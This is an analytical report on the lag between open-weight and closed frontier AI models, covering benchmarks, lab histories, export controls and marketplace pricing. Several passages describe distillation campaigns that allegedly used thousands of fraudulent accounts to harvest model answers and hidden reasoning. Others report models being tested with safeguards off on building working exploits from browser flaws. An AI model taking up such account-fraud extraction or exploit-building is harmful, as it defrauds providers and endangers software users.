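Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The average is raised by the 14-month lag behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024. It also excludes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which helped to shorten the average lag for open-weight models. In September 2026, Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, reported that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

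Lags in particular fields tend to be at the longer end of the range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

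### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, that open-weight models are catching up. Because every benchmark eventually saturates, they choose tests that mattered in each of three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from that era.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
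|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months begin in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The tests for the agentic era involve long jobs such as software engineering and online research. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab discovers a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. In their data, the copying takes about half as long each time.

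That pattern is based on three cases and depends heavily on which closed model catch-up is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 represents the agentic era, the catch-up time fell by about 30% from the previous era rather than by half.

The result changes even more if we start from the last important model of each era instead of an early one. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last frontier model of the early scaling era, about seven and a half months after its release. In the reasoning era, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no open-weight model passed it on the ECI until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months later. The two cases use different tests, but together they would suggest that catching up had become slower.

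Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that two ways of combining test scores also give different answers. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. On the Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them stayed almost flat for the whole period, at just under five months.

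Coding explains much of the difference. Open-weight models went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two months behind, but fell moderately further behind on most other benchmarks. In an index, a strong result in one skill can make up for a weak result in another.

| Model | Coding score | Reasoning score | Index (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier nine months ago | 40 | 40 | 40 |
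| Closed frontier three months ago | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Closed frontier one month ago | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Open-weight model today | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The open-weight model is three months behind on the index, but one month behind in coding and nine months behind in reasoning, an average of five. The index badly understates the lag for a customer who needs both skills, though it is a better guide for one who mainly needs coding.

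Dborin's straight line had the gap reaching zero on December 3, but Raschka's figure for that day was 93 days. The projection failed within six months, although Raschka used the Progress Index, a different index from the one Dborin had extended.

The trend in the lag also depends on the period measured. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, covers 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same, usually at every five percentage points. By this method, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The lag can therefore appear to be shrinking if the trend line starts in 2023 but growing if it starts in 2025.

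Llama 3.1 405B shows how much estimates of the lag depend on definitions. It matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, and SemiAnalysis says it ended a 17-month wait.

The evidence for a general decline is weak, but the decline in coding looks real. That is bad news for Anthropic in particular, because programming tools are a large part of its business.

### Tests that developers can't prepare for

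A common objection to all these figures is that open-weight developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks. Training a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test raises its score more than its usefulness. Closed labs can do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do comparatively worse when the test questions are private.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model matched closed models that were about two months old.

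| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | no, but some outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |

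CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, so its findings on a Chinese model call for some caution. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, ran DeepSeek's model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond.

The public tests in the table are also the easier ones, and two of them are nearly saturated. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are both harder and less public. Either difference could explain the larger gaps on them, so the table doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model for the public tests.

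An eight-month lag can make a big difference in practice. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The WeirdML team found a similar contrast across many more models. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The team gives two reasons why the private figure may be too high. Some testers run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions may perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath questions, which could have helped its models reach high scores early. But the team suspects the lag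 on real work is longer still, because closed labs get more feedback from business customers.

According to Interconnects, open-weight models have a similar weakness. They do unexpectedly well on many tests but fall far behind on unfamiliar ones such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. In use, they handle long inputs less well, and users have to restart them more often.

Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they say they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

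### Short tasks and long ones

Cybersecurity tests suggest that the lag also depends on task length. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 narrow problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. Both lags were shorter than those the institute measured in 2025.

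The gap looked much wider when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

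A small weakness at each step could produce gaps like these, which would favor the leading labs as customers hand over longer jobs.

Cybersecurity is unusual, though, so these results may not carry over to other fields. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers can't buy all the ability they measured. Moonshot also deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so part of the lag in this field is now intentional. But Kimi K3 had a similar weakness in mathematics (The Decoder, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*), and Moonshot has no obvious safety reason to hold back there.

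### Models that labs hold back

Every lag in this section is measured from a public release, but labs have their models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. The lag would be 289 days, or about nine and a half months, if measured from the end of training.

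Followers also need time between training and release, so this method somewhat overstates their disadvantage. The public lag is the right measure for sales, since customers can only buy access to released models. The private lag matters more if a lab uses its unreleased models to develop the next ones.

Closed labs may also find advantages that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects them to pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on user feedback. Open-weight developers get much less of this feedback because many people run the models on their own machines. Interconnects still sees the long-run outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, since followers need revenue to pay for better models.

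### What a few months are worth

A lag of three to seven months is far too short to be a lasting lead by itself. It is barely longer than the recent lags of two to six months among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a lab stopped improving its models, customers could probably download an equally good one within a year, even if the lag on private tests is the more accurate measure.

But the leading labs keep releasing new models while others catch up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average during the agentic era. By the time an open-weight model matches one of theirs, they have usually released two to four more, and many customers have already stopped using the older model.

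How much this delay protects a lab depends on how quickly its sales move to newer models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimated that a model version loses 94% of its market share in a year if rivals keep pace. At that rate, it loses half of its share in three months and about 80% in seven. If the market stays the same size and a free equivalent appears after three to seven months, the lab will already have earned between half and 80% of the model's lifetime revenue.

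That can be long enough to recover the cost of training. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. At a gross margin of 70%, this leaves about $3.9 billion a month, which would pay for a $5 billion training run in less than six weeks if Anthropic had no other costs. If the cost of training tripled and revenue stayed the same, recovering it would take almost four months, which is longer than the roughly two months Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Fable 5.1.

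Some customers will stop needing the newest model, since models six months behind can already do difficult work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on versions that hadn't been updated, for about $1,000 each. To keep charging high prices, the leading labs have to keep finding customers with harder problems.

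The leading labs also have to renew their lead every few months. For a lab to have a 90% chance of staying ahead of open-weight models for a year, it needs about a 94% chance of success at each renewal if those models lag by seven months, and about 97% if they lag by three. The labs have a good record so far. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have caught up only once since GPT-4, in the summer of 2024, and OpenAI moved ahead again within two months. But Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run to 2045, and even with a seven-month lag it would have to renew its lead more than 30 times before the last payment is due.

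## Companies that caught up, overtook or fell behind

Since 2023, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, and Google has fallen behind and caught up again. xAI and Meta each caught up with the leading labs and then dropped back. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, came close to the leading labs with much less money.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in business sales

In early 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT, Microsoft's backing and a valuation about seven times the one Anthropic was seeking. Anthropic's revenue was still only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to a later securities filing reported by Fortune. In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Pejic. Businesses accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in February. If that share hadn't changed, they paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion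 in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's total revenue.

Anthropic managed this even though OpenAI usually had the top-scoring model. It concentrated on business customers and especially programmers, and built Claude Code for them.

Pejic thinks OpenAI made a key mistake by putting consumers ahead of businesses. Gryc took nearly the opposite view in July in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* (2026), arguing that OpenAI's consumer products, voice features and hardware would protect it better than anything Anthropic had. Anthropic leases its data centers, so its costs rise with its sales, and almost anyone can build a tool that competes with Claude Code. He expected Anthropic to struggle to remain the leading model maker.

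Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the quarter that began that month. But it had grown much faster in the previous quarter, and competition probably caused part of the slowdown, so Gryc may have been right but early. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times that amount, though the accounting differs somewhat.

### Google falls back and returns

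Google had more researchers, chips and data than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared. In 2017, its researchers had also published the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models. Google still took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Google took first place twice in 2025 but lost it within weeks each time. By mid-June 2026, it was about five months of progress behind OpenAI. Gemini 4 Argon brought Google back near the front in October, ten months after it last held first place.

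Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This doesn't explain why Google fell behind, since it was already one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

Google could afford the wait because of its other businesses. Pejic points out that it designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and reaches consumers through search and smartphones. Profits from search kept paying for research, and Google's stake in Anthropic let it gain something from a rival's success.

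A company that sells only AI has less time to recover. A ten-month slump would threaten the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for its computing contracts.

### xAI's cluster and Meta's Llama 4

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, announced xAI in July 2023. The next year it built a computing cluster with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Grok 4, released in July 2025, brought xAI close to the frontier two years after the company was announced.

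Distillation, as well as its cluster, helped xAI catch up. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distill one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

xAI soon lost ground. In June 2026 its best model was 7 points below the frontier and about six months behind. The company is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Gryc considers this a strength, because the owner of a data center can make money from whichever model is best. It also means that Musk is helping a competitor stay ahead.

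Meta, which had even more money, roughly matched the best closed models in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. But many users found its successor, Llama 4, weaker than Meta's benchmark results had suggested. Meta had sent LM Arena a different version from the one it published in April 2025. It never released Behemoth, the largest planned Llama 4 model.

That June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. Meta's capital spending that year was about $70 billion, much of it on data centers. But by February 2026, Meta was about a year and a half behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores. Its next model, Muse Spark, reduced the lag to about six months by June, which was no better than the leading open-weight developers had done with far smaller budgets.

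xAI rose in the same year that Meta fell, and both had more than 100,000 advanced chips. A large cluster may be necessary to reach the frontier quickly, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Meta's trouble probably lay in its research decisions or management, though outsiders have little firm evidence about either.

Neither company has regained a place among the leaders. In December 2026 Pejic listed Grok and Llama among the products that "lack clout in the market." Gryc had reported in July that Meta, like SpaceX, might lease server capacity to Anthropic.

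### How DeepSeek trained a model cheaply

The founder of a Chinese hedge fund started DeepSeek in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) collects estimates of what DeepSeek and other companies spent on computing.

| Training run | Estimated computing cost |
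|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | $170 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $79 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 | $5.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning for R1 | $0.3 million |

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the chip-hours used for the final training run alone by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure isn't what a newcomer would have to spend to build the same model from scratch.

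Much of the saving came from mixture-of-experts, a method that Google researchers had published in 2017. The model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this difference alone cut the arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek-V3 to about one eleventh of Llama's.

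Llama cost about 30 times as much, which leaves roughly another factor of three to explain. DeepSeek's engineering accounts for part of it. Its staff did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, and organized the work to suit the slower chips that US export controls allowed Nvidia to sell in China. The rest may come from different assumptions in the two estimates about the price of an hour of chip time.

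DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn the base model into R1. It gave the model problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded correct attempts. OpenAI had helped four months earlier by showing with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, though it kept its method secret. DeepSeek worked out its own method and published it.

It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek owed to distillation. Just Security argues that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" and reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' answers. In their 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied doing this deliberately for the base model, though they acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

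### Kimi K3

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. The company's financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million. Anthropic's run-rate revenue that month was over 200 times that figure.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights ten days later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported mixed results and said that K3 trailed both models overall and that users would notice the difference.

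| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, relative rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

Moonshot built on other people's published work. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its previous generation of models, describes a mixture-of-experts design similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The company also adopted Muon, a published method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon had produced substantially better models than the standard method with the same amount of computing.

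K3 added several methods that Moonshot had developed itself. Ordinary attention relates each token to every earlier one, so it requires a lot of computation for long documents. Kimi Delta Attention requires less because it keeps a summary of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in the released version of K3 use this method, while the other 24 can still look up exact details. K3 also uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or less than 4%.

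With another change, Attention Residuals, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all together equally. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot had published both this and Kimi Delta Attention before the launch, so its rivals can copy them too.

Moonshot estimates that its changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. If leading labs triple their computing every year, as they did until 2024, a 2.5-fold improvement equals about ten months of that growth. But K2 had come out a year earlier, and the leading labs were also making training more efficient, so Moonshot gained on them only to the extent that its efficiency improved more than theirs.

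K3's total training cost is less clear than DeepSeek's, partly because Moonshot did not disclose its training data or methods at launch. Moonshot's small budget suggests that it used much less computing power than the leading labs. The US government disputes part of this account, with White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleging that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

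Clever engineering had brought Kimi K3 close to the frontier, but Moonshot didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted to use it. It had to pause new subscriptions after the launch, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Other companies could run the published weights on their own chips, which reduced the problem for users but gave those companies some of the revenue.

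### The dispute over distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's activity fit that company's product plans. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

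*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, calling Alibaba's activity between April 22 and June 5 the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

The argument became a diplomatic dispute after K3's release. On July 22 Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, but Chow noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quoted Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS," since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15.

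That is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9, before a three-week interruption, and a lab can add examples from another model late in training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

China's government rejected the accusations too. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar claims, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026).

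In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency widened the accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024.

On September 30, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reported 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, aimed at the hidden reasoning behind the models' answers. The campaign began in July, which was probably too late to contribute much to K3 but early enough to help with K3.1 Pro in October.

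Together, the accusations make it likely that people at several Chinese labs collected answers from American models on a large scale. But most of the detailed evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't check, and none of it measures how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could have had a small or a large effect. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Moonshot trained K2. But the last stages of training use far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million good ones could matter a great deal. At Fable 5.1's list price for generated text, 6.8 billion tokens would cost only $340,000.

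Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's strongest. If distillation were the main cause of progress, MiniMax should have pulled well ahead of the other two. The comparison is rough because the counts cover only the activity that Anthropic detected on its own models.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena (formerly LM Arena), told The Information that Moonshot's Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese labs advance simply by learning from American ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

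Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth more if their rivals can only imitate them, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, and investors would pay more for a company that makes its own discoveries.

American law may not help the leading labs much against distillation. Sokhansanj argues that copyright, patents and trade secrets all apply poorly to it, since the follower learns from answers that any customer could receive. A lab has a stronger case against someone who uses false identities to get around a ban.

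### Leads interrupted by governments and safety tests

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

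The 19-day interruption would have cost Fable 5 about 13% of its lifetime revenue, assuming that a model loses 94% of its market share in a year and that none of the missed sales come back. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so the company as a whole probably lost less. The entire interruption fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144%, according to Fortune.

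Rivals had a brief opportunity to win customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about the same as Fable 5, so customers could switch without giving up much, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. But the government also restrained OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to a limited group first at the government's request. Moonshot included GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests by mid-July, which suggests that the restriction didn't last long. The effect on customers may last longer. They now know that a supplier's best model can become unavailable overnight, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

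Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

OpenAI's competitors made more visible gains this time. Google made a comeback in October. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and then passed it, but OpenAI caught up again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the delay may have kept OpenAI out of first place for a few weeks or made no difference.

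OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Even delays of a few weeks would matter if they became routine. If a follower is two months behind and the leader holds each model back for an extra month, the follower's lag in public releases falls to one month, unless it delays its own releases too. The leader can usually keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so the delay hurts its sales more than its research.

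Governments can also protect a lead by restricting the followers. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already released as open source and promises simpler licensing for new open-source releases.

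If China applied the rules strictly, foreign customers might lose the free alternatives that limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. That hasn't happened so far. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the proposal. US sanctions could have the same effect, and The Next Web reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of imposing them over Chinese open models. A lead that depends on such rules could end with a change of policy, however good the company's research is.

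### Companies that failed quietly

These cases are few, and they are well known because they were dramatic. That makes catching up look easier than it is. Suppose 30 well-funded companies tried to reach the frontier and four succeeded, a rate of 13%. A history of the six most famous attempts might include all four successes, and a reader would conclude that two in three attempts succeed.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In March 2024 it released a model that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4 and took 40% as much computing power to train. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff.

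## What customers use and pay for

A follower can match a leading lab's model without winning its customers. Most of the evidence about what customers buy comes from Anthropic's prospectus and from marketplaces where developers can use models from many companies. Open-weight models now process most of the text on these marketplaces, but customers still spend most of their money on closed models. Customers may be willing to pay a lot for the most capable models, or the jobs that still go to closed models may just be the expensive ones.

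### Most of the tokens, least of the money

In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) read weekly figures for paid use of OpenRouter off one of the company's charts. Open-weight models' share of paid tokens rose from 32% in January 2026 to about 70% in October, but closed models still took 72% of spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of all tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, while closed models still took nearly three quarters of spending.

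Nicolas also gives average prices, which make it possible to check his figures and to see how spending has changed.

| Paid use on OpenRouter | Share of tokens | Price per million tokens | Spending per 100 million tokens sold | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, January | 68% | $1.21 | $82 | 90% |
| Open-weight, January | 32% | $0.28 | $9 | 10% |
| Closed, October | 30% | $0.52 | $16 | 73% |
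| Open-weight, October | 70% | $0.084 | $6 | 27% |

The January prices average 91 cents per million tokens. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026) cites 88 cents for the same month from OpenRouter's report, so the chart readings seem about right.

Total paid spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Closed models' revenue rose about sevenfold, while spending on open-weight models grew more than 20-fold from a much smaller base. As a result, closed models' share of spending fell from about 90% to under three quarters.

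Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put open-weight models at 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, when they accounted for under 4% of spending. By August they had reached 56% of tokens, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Anthropic's share of spending still rose, from 61% in June to nearly two thirds in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

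Zhang reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter spending on programming fell from 76% in January to 39% in November. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek together took 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. These spending shares are stronger evidence of competition than the token counts, because the three Chinese companies took a third of the spending even though they charge much less per token.

Neither marketplace represents the whole industry. In late 2025 OpenRouter was processing about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to a16z's *State of AI*. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, so customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone had reported annualized revenue of $47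 billion two months earlier.

People who use model marketplaces like to switch models, so a large company with a direct contract may behave differently. OpenRouter and Vercel benefit if developers believe they need access to many models.

The figures probably also miss a lot of open-weight use, since anyone can run these models privately. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies on the sales of three startups that run open-weight models for other businesses, because he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft report such sales separately from their other cloud sales.

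### Why the price premium grew

A closed-model token on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much as an open-weight one in January and 6.2 times as much by October. Nicolas argues that customers wouldn't pay this premium if the models were interchangeable. He thinks the premium persists because Anthropic and OpenAI have already released a better model by the time an open-weight one catches up.

But the premium grew because open-weight prices fell faster than closed ones, by 70% per token compared with 57%. In dollars, the gap shrank from 93 cents per million tokens to about 44 cents. Labs earn their profit in dollars, so a higher price ratio doesn't necessarily mean that customers value a lab's lead more.

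Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $1 and fails 20% of the time, a closed model fails 5% of the time, and each failure costs the customer $20. The closed model saves the customer an average of $3 per job in failures, so the customer should pay up to $4 for it, or four times the open-weight price. If the open-weight price falls to $0.30, the customer should pay up to $3.30 for the closed model. That is 11 times the open-weight price, although the closed lab has to charge less than before.

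In the same way, open-weight models can limit what a lab charges even if few customers choose them. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that they "don't need to win market share to set the price."

An average price can also change when every individual price stays the same. In the next example, this happens because developers start sending more of their open-weight work to a small, cheap model.

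| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model at $0.10 | 50% of open-weight tokens | 80% of open-weight tokens |
| Large open-weight model at $0.40 | 50% of open-weight tokens | 20% of open-weight tokens |
| Average open-weight price | $0.25 | $0.16 |
| Average closed price | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Premium | 4 times | 6.25 times |

Something like this has happened on both marketplaces. Zhang reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, handled 33% of the tokens used for writing software on OpenRouter in October and November. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5% but accounted for 27% of the spending, because its average price was $0.59 per million tokens and DeepSeek's was about $0.02.

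On Vercel, DeepSeek seems to have displaced cheap closed models more than expensive ones. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek rose from under 1% of tokens in April to second place in July. Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in a month, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. When cheap closed models lose customers, the average price paid for closed models rises, even if the labs that make the expensive ones have gained no pricing power.

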